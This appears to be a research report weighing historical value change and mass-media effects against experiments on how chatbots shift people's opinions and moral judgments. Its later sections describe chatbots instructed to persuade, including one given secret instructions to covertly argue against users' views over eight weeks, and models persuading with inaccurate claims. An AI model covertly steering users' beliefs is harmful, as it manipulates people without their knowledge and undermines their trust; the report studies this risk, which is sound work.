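Most of these panels asked mainly about attitudes and behaviour. Dutch researchers have also tracked values in the stricter sense, such as how much people care about security, power or pleasure. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for 12 years and found that values changed mainly among Millennials. How much each person valued achievement and conformity stayed stable. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which covers 11 years, finds change over a wider range of ages. People who joined the panel before their fifties moved towards more socially focused values, and most values seemed to settle from that age on.

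Kiley and Vaisey found a less regular pattern in American attitudes. People made lasting changes in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative only up to the age of 30. But of the 22 items on which age made a consistent difference, there were eight on which older people updated their views more. One of these was whether ageing parents should live with their children, a question that many people may not seriously consider until their own parents need help.

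A single speed of value change for living people would therefore hide large differences between ages and topics. If a chatbot's users are mostly in their twenties, the fair comparison is with how fast people that age changed in the past. Comparing them with the average for all adults could make ordinary change at that age look like the chatbot's influence.

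## How much value change did mass media cause?

Television spread in the same decades as families shrank and sexual norms loosened, but incomes, schooling and cities were growing too, so the timing proves little about television's effect. To measure a medium's effect, researchers look for places that received it earlier than others for reasons unrelated to local beliefs.

### Places the signal reached first

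In East Germany, distance and hills determined who could watch western television. Most of the country could pick it up, but people around Dresden and in the far north-east could not, and their views on family life had nothing to do with it. Economists call an accident of this kind a natural experiment. Where the signal arrives partway through the records, they can compare changes over the same years, as Wheaton did for states with and without an Equal Rights Amendment:

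effect of the medium = change where the signal arrived − change where it had not yet arrived

The two groups of places may differ at the start, but the method only works if they would have changed in the same direction and at the same speed without the signal. If the places that got the signal were already changing faster, the estimate of television's effect will include change that would have happened anyway.

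In *Television Role Models and Fertility* (2015), Bönisch and Hyll compared East German regions that could receive western television with the area around Dresden, which could not. They found that watching western programmes, which tended to show families with one child or none, led people to have fewer children. Because they did not compare the same region before and after it received western television, the result depends on Dresden having been otherwise similar to the rest of the country. It is also hard to predict a broadcast's effects from its content. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Kern and Hainmueller found that East Germans who could watch western television were more satisfied with their communist government, perhaps because the programmes offered them an escape.

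### Brazilian soap operas and births

The most detailed study of television and family size covers Brazil, where the total fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. The government had no population control policy, and advertising contraceptives was illegal for a time. Over the same period, the share of households with a television rose from 8 to 81 percent, and much of the country watched the evening soap operas, or novelas, of one network, Rede Globo.

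La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, coded the plots of 115 novelas that Globo broadcast between 1965 and 1999. Of the leading female characters under 50, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. This was partly because several of the writers opposed the military government and used their plots to criticize traditional values. The format also contributed, since a novela followed four or five families and large families would have meant too many characters. The programmes did not discuss family planning.

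Globo's signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Governments handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which makes it less likely that the signal's spread depended on local birth rates. But Globo reached the more developed areas first, and women there already had fewer children. In a comparison that adjusted only for the year, women in areas with the signal had 0.30 fewer children on average. When La Ferrara and colleagues compared each area with its own past and adjusted for changes in wealth, education and medical staff, the difference shrank to 0.03, which means that nine-tenths of the apparent effect had come from differences between the areas.

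They then used the ages of children living at home, from a 5 percent sample of the 1991 census, to work out which women had given birth in each year since 1979. That gave them 2.1 million observations, one per woman per year. On average, 9.4 percent of women gave birth each year, and the signal lowered that by 0.55 percentage points, or about 6 percent. Two more years of schooling among women was associated with a fall of about the same size.

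La Ferrara and colleagues followed births from ten years before the signal arrived to ten years after. They found no decline beforehand, a drop almost immediately afterwards, and then a roughly constant gap. Areas that would get the signal by the next census showed no effect in advance, and a signal in a neighbouring area made no difference either.

Women under 25 hardly changed their behaviour. Among those aged 25 to 34, the yearly chance of a birth fell by 0.9 percentage points from an average of 13.5 percent, and among those aged 35 to 44 it fell by 0.7 points from 5.7 percent. Television seems to have led women to stop having children earlier rather than start later. The effect was largest for women without schooling, at about 1.4 points, and disappeared for women with between seven and eight years of education.

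### Soap operas or television in general?

Television could lower births without changing anyone's values, for instance by giving couples something else to do in the evening. La Ferrara and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that the novelas mattered, but they describe this evidence as only suggestive.

Viewers paid close attention to the characters. In a sample of 366 areas, the 20 most common names for children born in 1994 included the name of a main character from that year's novelas in 33 percent of the areas with the signal, compared with 8.5 percent of the others. But naming a child after a character doesn't show that the parents wanted a family like the character's.

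Births also fell more among women close in age to the heroines. The signal lowered the yearly chance of a birth by 0.45 percentage points for most women, but by 0.75 points for those within four years of a leading character's age in the previous year's novelas. Hours spent watching less easily explain this difference, because the heroines' ages went up and down from year to year.

The third piece of evidence comes from a rival network, SBT, which relied on imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas. Its arrival had no statistically significant effect on births. The estimate was a fall of 0.23 points, with a margin of error from a fall of nearly 0.6 points to a rise of 0.1. That range barely includes an effect as large as Globo's, so the result is weak evidence that imported programmes had less influence.

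In *Television and Divorce* (2009), Chong and La Ferrara applied the same method to the censuses of 1970, 1980 and 1991. The share of women who were separated or divorced rose significantly after Globo's signal arrived, and rose more in smaller areas, where the signal reached a larger part of the population. The Inter-American Development Bank, which published the study, noted that the data on divorce were less extensive than the data on births. Brazil legalized divorce in 1977, between the first two censuses. The law applied everywhere, so it can't by itself explain a difference between areas, but people in some areas may have been quicker to use it.

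### Cable television in Indian villages

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster 2009) has data on opinions, which censuses don't record, as well as on births. It uses a yearly survey of women in 180 places in India, nearly all of them villages, from 2001 to 2003. Cable television arrived in 21 of these places during the survey, while 91 had it throughout and 68 never did. Jensen and Oster found that after cable arrived, women became less accepting of domestic violence, less likely to want their next child to be a son, and more independent in household decisions. Fertility fell, and school enrolment rose for some groups of children. The changes appeared in the same year as cable, which surprised researchers who thought Indian gender norms were deeply rooted.

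*All You Need is Cable TV?* (Iversen and Palmer-Jones, 2018) reanalysed the data and reproduced most of the published results, but found that the changes were narrower than the summary measures implied. For each of six situations, the survey asked whether a husband may beat his wife. The table gives the estimated effect of cable on each answer, in percentage points.

| Reason for the beating | Change in acceptance | Larger than chance would explain? |
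|---|---|---|
| She cooks badly | −7.1 | Yes |
| She misuses household money | −5.4 | Yes |
| She neglects the children | −3.6 | Yes |
| She shows disrespect | −2.8 | No |
| He suspects her of being unfaithful | +1.3 | No |
| She leaves home without telling him | +1.6 | No |

The average change is a fall of 2.7 points. Jensen and Oster described the second item as asking about a wife whose family fails to provide expected money or jewellery, but interviewers asked about a wife who misuses money. Without that item, the overall effect on tolerance of violence is only marginally significant.

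The share of women who rejected beating in all six situations did not change. A woman may change her attitude to one situation, for example by deciding that a burnt dinner doesn't justify a beating, and still hold the more general value that a husband has the right to hit his wife.

Cable also made almost no difference to women without education, who were 54 percent of the sample, whereas in Brazil women without schooling responded most. A lack of viewing does not fully explain the Indian result, because in villages with cable, 83 percent of uneducated women in households with a television watched at least once a week, as did 38 percent of those in households without one. Perhaps the heroines of Indian cable television were too unlike these women to influence them, though the survey did not record which programmes people saw.

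Berk Özler, an economist who discussed the reanalysis on a World Bank blog, criticized splitting an index into its parts, an exercise that editors often cut from papers unless it yields important insights. He has a point, since anyone who examines enough items and subgroups will find some that show no effect. But the estimate of zero effect on complete rejection of violence still matters, because that belief is what most people would call the value.

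A more serious weakness is that only 21 villages changed their access to cable. Iversen and Palmer-Jones simulated surveys of this design and found that such surveys would usually miss effects of the size reported. When a study is that imprecise, its statistically significant estimates tend to be too large, and some are false positives. Another change in those villages that year, such as a new road, could also have affected the answers. The effect on school enrolment looks particularly doubtful. In separate data from Tamil Nadu, most of the link between enrolment and years of cable access disappeared when the reanalysis adjusted for the quality of school buildings and for teaching in English.

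Earlier attempts to change Indian attitudes through television had disappointing results. *Hum Log*, a 1984–85 soap opera designed to promote women's equality, drew 90 percent of the audience in northern India. Research cited by Iversen and Palmer-Jones found that viewers were intensely involved with the characters, but that the show did not make them more aware of women's issues.

### A programme that reached everyone at once

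An American reality series seemed to have an even faster effect than the novelas. *16 and Pregnant*, which began on MTV in 2009, followed teenagers through pregnancy and the first months with a baby. Kearney and Levine (2015) estimated in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* that the show reduced teenage births by 4.3 percent within 18 months, about a quarter of the decline in that period.

MTV broadcast the series nationwide on the same day, so Kearney and Levine could not compare areas that got it earlier with areas that got it later. Instead, they compared areas where many young people already watched MTV with areas where few did. They found that births fell faster where MTV was popular, and that searches and tweets about birth control increased when episodes were on.

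Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2020) objected in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* that birth rates in the two kinds of area were already following different trends before the series began. When they allowed birth trends to differ by an area's ethnic mix or unemployment rate, the effect disappeared. They also found an "effect" when they ran the same comparison for years long before the first episode. The increase in searches may still be real, since it does not rest on this comparison. But Kearney and Levine's estimate that the series caused a quarter of the decline has no sound basis and does not belong in a yardstick for AI.

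The Brazilian study passes the test that this one fails, because births in an area did not start to fall faster until Globo arrived.

### Radio and broadband

Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding at random who receives a broadcast. Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen did this in Burkina Faso for *The Media or the Message?* (2021). Eight of 16 local radio stations, chosen at random, ran an intensive family planning campaign for two and a half years. The researchers also gave radios to some women in areas with and without the campaign. The campaign raised the use of modern contraception by 5.9 percentage points and changed what women believed about contraceptives, but it did not change how many children they wanted.

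In areas without the campaign, women who received a radio became 5.2 percentage points less likely to use contraception and became more conservative about the roles of men and women. The figure is imprecise, but it contradicts the idea that mass media modernize people regardless of what is broadcast.

Researchers have less evidence about the internet, partly because people with the same connection see different things. Guldi and Herbst (2017), in *Offline Effects of Online Connecting*, compared American counties as broadband spread between 1999 and 2007. They attributed at least 7 percent of the decline in teenage births over those years to broadband. Teenagers may have found information about contraception online or spent more time at home, so the result is weak evidence that they came to value early motherhood less.

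### How much of the historical change?

None of the authors of the Brazilian study calculated what share of the national fall in births was due to Globo, but their figures allow a rough estimate. A woman has about 35 childbearing years, from 15 to 49. If the signal lowers her chance of giving birth by 0.55 points in each of them, she has about 0.19 fewer children in total:

35 × 0.0055 ≈ 0.19

Between 1970 and 1991 the total fertility rate fell by 2.9 children, so the signal accounts for 6 to 7 percent of the fall in an area that received it. By 1991, 86 percent of areas received it, so the national share is close to 6 percent. The national figure weights every area equally, although some have many more people than others.

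A second calculation uses the number of children women had already had, which fell from 2.98 to 2.36 on average. La Ferrara and colleagues found that each year with Globo's signal lowered this number by 0.01. By 1991 the average area had received the signal for less than eight years, so it could explain at most 0.08 of the fall of 0.62, or about 13 percent.

Both shares could be too low if people in areas with the signal passed new ideas on to relatives in areas without it. Births would then have fallen in both, and comparing them would miss that part of the effect. The shares could also be too high if something else that lowered births tended to arrive with the signal. Television cannot have started the decline, because Fernández-Villaverde and Guner date its beginning to 1956, nine years before Globo went on the air.

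The next table compares the Brazilian result with the others that are credible enough to convert. The shares for Brazil and all the speeds are this report's calculations from the published estimates.

| Medium and outcome | Estimated effect | Share of the total change | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globo's signal and births in Brazil | 0.19 fewer children per woman | 6 to 13 percent of the fall, 1970–1991 | 0.009 children per woman per year over 21 years |
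| Broadband and teenage births in the United States | Fewer births | At least 7 percent of the fall, 1999–2007 | Not available in points |
| Cable and acceptance of wife-beating in India | 2.7 points lower on average | None, because no matching trend exists | About 2.7 points in the first year |
| Radio campaign and contraception in Burkina Faso | 5.9 points higher | Not available | 2.4 points per year over two and a half years |

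Cable's share of the change in India can't be calculated because the national trend is unclear and, for one survey item, ran the other way. Iversen and Palmer-Jones compared two rounds of India's national health survey, from around 1999 and 2006. In four of the states that Jensen and Oster studied, many more women accepted beating as a punishment for infidelity in the second round, although television had spread rapidly between the two. Cable also made no difference to women's acceptance of beating for some reasons, including infidelity.

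At 2.7 points per year, cable would have changed Indian attitudes about as fast as religion lost importance in Greece, the fastest decline among the national figures for religion. But the Greek decline continued for ten years, while the survey suggests that cable caused a one-time change in the year it arrived. Spread over a decade, that change is 0.27 points per year. Globo's effect also looks like a one-time change. Measured over its first year, it lowered fertility by 0.19 children per woman, faster than the national decline of 0.14 per year. Measured over the full 21 years, it is a small fraction of the national decline in that period.

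### Broadcasting and conversation

A typical novela had between 60 and 80 million viewers, and all of them saw the same heroine. This seems to have limited Globo's influence, because the effect was two-thirds larger among women close in age to a leading character, and only about a third of women were that close in any given year. A chatbot can adapt its examples to each user's age and circumstances. If resemblance matters as much in conversation as it did in Brazil, adaptation alone could make a chatbot's influence on an average user larger than a broadcast's influence on an average viewer.

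The people these studies followed could also choose not to watch, and many had no television. La Ferrara and colleagues measured the effect of living within reach of the signal, whether or not a woman ever saw a novela. On average over the period, 41 percent of households owned a set. If only women in those households watched, the effect on a viewer was about 0.07 children, compared with 0.03 for all women within reach of the signal. Experiments with AI usually assign people to use a chatbot and measure the effect on those users, so the comparable historical figure is the one for viewers.

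Finally, viewers cannot get a reply from a broadcast. A Brazilian woman who thought that only the rich could afford to be happy with one child could not put this to the heroine and get an answer. But she could discuss it with neighbours who had seen the same programme, and such conversations may have spread a broadcast's influence beyond its audience. In the Indian villages, women in households without a television also reported more independence after cable arrived. Some had watched at a neighbour's house, and others may have picked up the new ideas in conversation. Chatbot users each have a different, private exchange, so they have no shared episode to discuss the next day. An AI system could therefore influence its users more than television influenced its viewers, while its influence spreads less through a village.

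## How far do conversations with AI move people's values, and for how long?

In the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, one conversation with a chatbot moved people's agreement with a policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. About 2 of those points remained after a median of ten months. Researchers have measured moral judgments less often than policy opinions, and lasting values even less often. Most of the experiments tested chatbots instructed to change people's minds, so they provide little evidence about how ordinary use influences people.

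### One conversation about a policy

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some talked with a person and others with an AI model instructed to persuade by providing information. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

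Across the first two experiments, the AI models raised agreement by an average of 13.9 points compared with the control group. Randomly recruited members of the public raised it by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a person.

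The AI models seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models' advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims were also more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

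New information can change people's opinions without changing their values, as may have happened with Americans' approval of working wives. A woman who wants cheaper housing may turn against rent control because a chatbot tells her it discourages building. If the chatbot was wrong, she now opposes a policy that would have served her values.

Other large experiments also found that chatbots can persuade, though the size of the effect varied. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The effect may have been smaller than for policy proposals because voters probably have firmer views on presidential candidates. In *Benchmarking Political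 Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

Evidence is mixed on whether chatbots are more persuasive when they adapt to each user, which a broadcast cannot do. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored messages nor interaction with the AI had much more effect than a single generic message. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalization had only small effects.

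Argyle and colleagues also measured democratic reciprocity toward political opponents, which is closer to a value than a policy attitude is. The AI messages moved policy attitudes and support for candidates, but their effects on reciprocity were weaker and inconsistent. People may therefore change their minds about a policy without becoming more willing to respect those who disagree with them.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

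Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot discusses its topic only when it comes up in conversation. They built a chatbot platform that ran DeepSeek V3.2 by default and offered Claude Sonnet 5 as an alternative. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and after participants had used the platform for at least four weeks, randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

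One group of 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. It was told to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. Another 1,106 people used an ordinary version. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. Participants knew they might encounter persuasive information, and were paid for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

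Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one, so the true effect could be zero or more than three times the estimate. A more sensitive index of three questions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069, so a small effect is likely but not certain. The single open conversation changed support by 21 points, with an interval from 16.9 to 24.9.

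The 21-point change is in the percentage of people who would support the payment, whereas the 13.9-point change in Hackenburg and colleagues' study is in average agreement on a scale. A small average change on a scale can move many people from opposition to support if they start close to the line between the two. The larger figure therefore doesn't show that this conversation was more persuasive than those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

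The covert group received much less persuasion than the open group. Four in ten of its participants never saw basic income mentioned, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to give the chatbot more chances to bring it up. When the chatbot did mention it, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

The two measurements also differed in timing. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while the covert group might have seen its last argument weeks before the final survey. The covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations among participants who had an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, and 0.06 among those who had one in the previous week. Participants were not randomly assigned to these groups, but the difference is consistent with the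 effect fading over time.

More covert arguments might not have moved participants' views further. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for persuasion received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. That comparison is too imprecise to rule out an added effect from repetition. The covert group was also slightly more likely than the control group to think the platform was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

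### How quickly the effects fade

Velez and colleagues planned to survey participants again four weeks later, which could have shown how much of the 21 points lasted, but they dropped the plan because the covert effect was so small. They had already run a pilot on the same platform, though, that tracked an effect for nine weeks. For about a week, 4,423 participants used a chatbot that either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account whenever the topic came up. The researchers paid participants to raise the topic, so the pilot was closer to an open conversation than to covert persuasion in everyday use.

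Hackenburg and colleagues have the longest follow-up. In September 2026 they heard back from 2,782 participants, about two-thirds of those in their experiments on opinions. The table gives the effects in both studies and their persistence, meaning the share of the first effect that remained. The shares for the social media pilot are calculated by dividing the later effect by the first.

| Persuader and topic | First effect | Later effect | Delay | Share remaining |
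|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, British policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | about 10 months | 14 percent |
| Humans, British policies | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | about 10 months | 5 percent |
| AI, social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 | 3 weeks | 58 percent |
| AI, social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.03 | 9 weeks | 16 percent |

The interval for the 1.9-point effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so some effect of a single conversation probably lasted for most of a year. Chance could explain the remaining effects of the human persuaders and of social media after nine weeks. The two studies differ too much in topic and method to give a single rate of decay, but in both, more than four-fifths of the initial effect disappeared.

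The effects on behaviour faded too. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, three times as much as professional canvassers did. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

In the social media pilot, the chatbot changed what people believed about the evidence more than what they thought society should do. Participants became less likely to think that scientists consider social media harmful, and most of that change lasted eight weeks. Their views on banning children under 16 from social media barely changed, even at the start.

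Persuasion can also affect how firmly people hold a view. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that chatbots reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that chatbots could strengthen it. A survey that records only agreement or disagreement could miss this, because a person can give the same answer with less confidence.

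### Moral judgments and regression to the mean

One small experiment suggests that changes in moral judgment do not fade. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong for *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Participants read eight short scenes, such as one in which a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scene again.

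For four of the scenes, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Both chatbots used ByteDance's Doubao model. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all the scenes again. The table gives their average ratings.

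| Conversation | Participants | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral topic | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects lasted and grew stronger, but the increase after the first day could be due to chance. They suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than ordinary social influence, citing an earlier finding that people conform to others' opinions for no more than three days.

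Part of the movement, however, would have happened without persuasion. Suppose a student usually rates the manager's favouritism at about 6, but one day rates it 8 because a friend has just lost a job to the boss's nephew. The chatbot argues for leniency because 8 is above 5. Two weeks later the student is less angry and the rating returns to 6, which looks like successful persuasion.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more typical ones. It is a particular problem here because the chatbot argued high first ratings down and low ones up, the same directions they tend to drift anyway. The average for the neutral conversations can't reveal the problem because the downward and upward drifts largely cancel out.

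In their supplement, Teng and colleagues address this by splitting the neutral scenes by whether the first rating was above or below 5. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had moved significantly in the scenes where the chatbot argued, but not in the matching neutral scenes. The immediate effect therefore remains after this check, though the evidence for leniency is weak (*p* = 0.045).

The check does not support the claim about persistence. In their supplement, Teng and colleagues compare only the second ratings with the third for the two weeks that followed. High ratings in the neutral scenes fell significantly during that time, as expected from regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered did not. The chatbot's effect is the difference between these two groups of ratings, so although Teng and colleagues take the result as evidence that persuasion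 lasted, the effect shrank as the neutral ratings fell.

The researchers do not report a test comparing the first and third ratings with those for the split neutral scenes, which they would need to find out how much of the effect remained. The evidence on strictness is even weaker. The two-week comparison includes only about 20 people, and their ratings fell further according to the supplement but rose from 4.4 to 4.7 according to the main results.

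A rating of one manager's conduct is an attitude rather than a value, despite the paper's title. If the conversations had changed participants' general views of fairness, they might also have changed how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoers deserved. The overall effect on punishment was modest immediately afterward and had disappeared two weeks later. Teng and colleagues reply that punishment is a distinct judgment and that the chatbot's instructions did not target it.

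They also infer that participants were unaware of the persuasion, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But someone could find two chatbots equally convincing and still notice that one is arguing for something. When Velez and colleagues asked people directly whether the platform was trying to persuade, those it had been trying to persuade were more likely to say yes.

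Larger studies support the finding that AI can immediately change moral judgments. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that people trusted human advisers more than AI but were equally persuaded by both in everyday dilemmas. In another of their experiments, the AI's moral advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Moral advice may therefore work differently from policy arguments, which were more persuasive when they contained more claims.

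*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. They too trusted human advisers more than AI ones, but tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice. They moved most when the advice appealed to duties and rules rather than to the best overall outcome.

### Writing assistants that suggest opinions

An AI system can influence opinions without holding a conversation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant configured to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

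*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) extended this to other topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a social issue while an assistant suggested biased ways to complete their sentences, and their attitudes afterwards were closer to the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty, standardized tests and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

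A news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of its length. This is close to the effect of Hackenburg and colleagues' 14-minute debates. Opinions on the death penalty are also more closely tied to moral values than opinions on most policies. But the survey came straight after the writing task, so it can't show whether the shift lasted.

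One possible explanation is that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, so that someone who writes a paragraph against the death penalty comes to oppose it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Particle.news reports that attitudes also moved among people who did not accept the suggestions. It adds that most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice the bias, and that warnings about it made little difference.

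### Influence without instructions to persuade

Companies sell chatbots mainly to answer questions and help with tasks, and much less research has measured how that use affects people's opinions. A study described in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) asked popular chatbots simple questions about historical events and found that their summaries could shift readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade. Even factually accurate summaries could have this effect (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). Presumably readers were influenced by which facts the chatbots included and emphasized.

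In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people used a chatbot to help them decide whether to change American defence spending. Those whose chatbot framed the issue in terms of particular values changed their budgets significantly compared with those who used a neutral one. Because the researchers chose the frames, the study shows that a chatbot's framing can affect spending decisions, but doesn't measure how often ordinary chatbots have this effect.

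Of the experiments on ordinary help, the one by Rahman and colleagues comes closest to measuring values. People who discussed a dilemma with a chatbot briefly gave more weight to self-interested values. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others, such as a better job in another city against a partner's wish to stay. Rahman and colleagues instructed the chatbots to help people think, but not to recommend an action or promote a value.

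The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, relative to the control group, mostly because participants gave more weight to values such as achievement and power. They did not report caring much less about other people. On the next dilemma, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the differences from the control group ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points and could all be due to chance.

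The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the control group's fixed text, so the extra time to think, rather than anything the chatbots wrote, could have caused the shift. Participants' ratings of the chatbots did not predict how far their priorities moved, so asking users whether they like or trust an AI system may not reveal its influence on them.

A chatbot that deliberately targeted values might have a longer effect. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments without AI that tried to change people's value priorities, for instance by having them analyse why they held a value. The effects were small to medium, and the change from one 30-minute exercise was still detectable four weeks later.

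People may also become more receptive as they get used to a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found that participants took slightly more of a chatbot's advice with each session, though at first they took less from personalized versions than from the ordinary one. On Velez and colleagues' platform, average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale before the persuasion began. A single session with an unfamiliar chatbot could therefore understate the influence of one that somebody consults every day, but neither trust nor advice-taking measures values.

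Even the eight-week trial can't show what ordinary use does to people's views. Everyone in it used a chatbot, so any influence common to all versions would cancel out when Velez and colleagues compared the groups. Measuring that influence requires a group that goes without a chatbot, or uses something else, for the same period. This matters most for companion chatbots. A man who confides in one every evening may gradually come to expect his friends to disagree less or be more patient, and a ten-minute experiment can't detect that.

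Some subjects come up too rarely for a chatbot to have much direct effect on most users' views of them. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in September 2026, in which about 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting and about 6 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. But conversations about other things can also involve values, as Rahman and colleagues' dilemmas about jobs and families show, so the share of political conversations understates the opportunities for influence.

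### Are users' values becoming more alike?

If hundreds of millions of people consult a few similar models, their values could converge even if no single conversation has much effect. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) describes the worry that models consistently favour some values and suppress others. Studies of this kind usually examine the models' answers, which do not show whether users adopt the same priorities.

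There is better evidence that people's writing is converging. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which people who used AI wrote in more similar styles, even when their models came from different companies. But people can use the same words for different ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared programs submitted to contests on the website Kaggle. The code had become more alike in its wording, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems had converged.

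Rahman and colleagues tested directly whether people's values became more alike. They summarized each participant's values as four scores, one for each broad group of values, and measured how far these were from the average scores of the other participants in the same group. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's priorities in nearly the same direction, but people can all move the same way without becoming more alike. Right after the conversations, participants' rankings of values had become slightly more varied than the control group's, but by the next task there was no detectable difference.

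By the last task, the chatbot users did differ less in how strongly they favored some values over others, and fewer stood out for ranking some far above the rest. Participants' advice also contained words and ideas from their own conversations, but it did not become detectably more similar across the group. With 50 people per group and one conversation each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest convergence, and it could not have detected one that takes years to develop.

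## How can a two-week experiment be compared with decades of change?

Eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot moved opinion on basic income by 1 percentage point, which Velez and colleagues describe as a modest effect. At the same pace, opinion would move by 6.5 points per year. In Gallup's polls, the importance of religion in Greece fell by 2.8 points per year, which was unusually fast. An effect that looks small in a trial could therefore be fast by historical standards if it continued and reached a whole country, but a short trial can't show whether either would happen.

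### The conversion

A simple formula turns an experimental result into an estimate for a population:

population shift = reach × average induced shift × persistence − opposing shift

Reach is the share of the population that uses the AI system. The average induced shift is measured among those users, in percentage points, and persistence is the share of that shift that remains later. The opposing shift is how far the population is pushed back by influences the experiment left out, such as a chatbot that a rival campaign launches in response. It excludes influences that would have existed anyway, because those also act on the control group.

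Suppose a chatbot reaches 40 percent of a country and moves its users by 5 points, half of which lasts a year, while a rival campaign offsets 0.2 points across the population. After a year, the population has shifted by 0.4 × 5 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 points.

Political scientists already use part of this formula. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of persuading voters through chatbots with the cost of persuading them through ordinary campaigning. It accounts for whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it, which correspond roughly to reach and induced shift.

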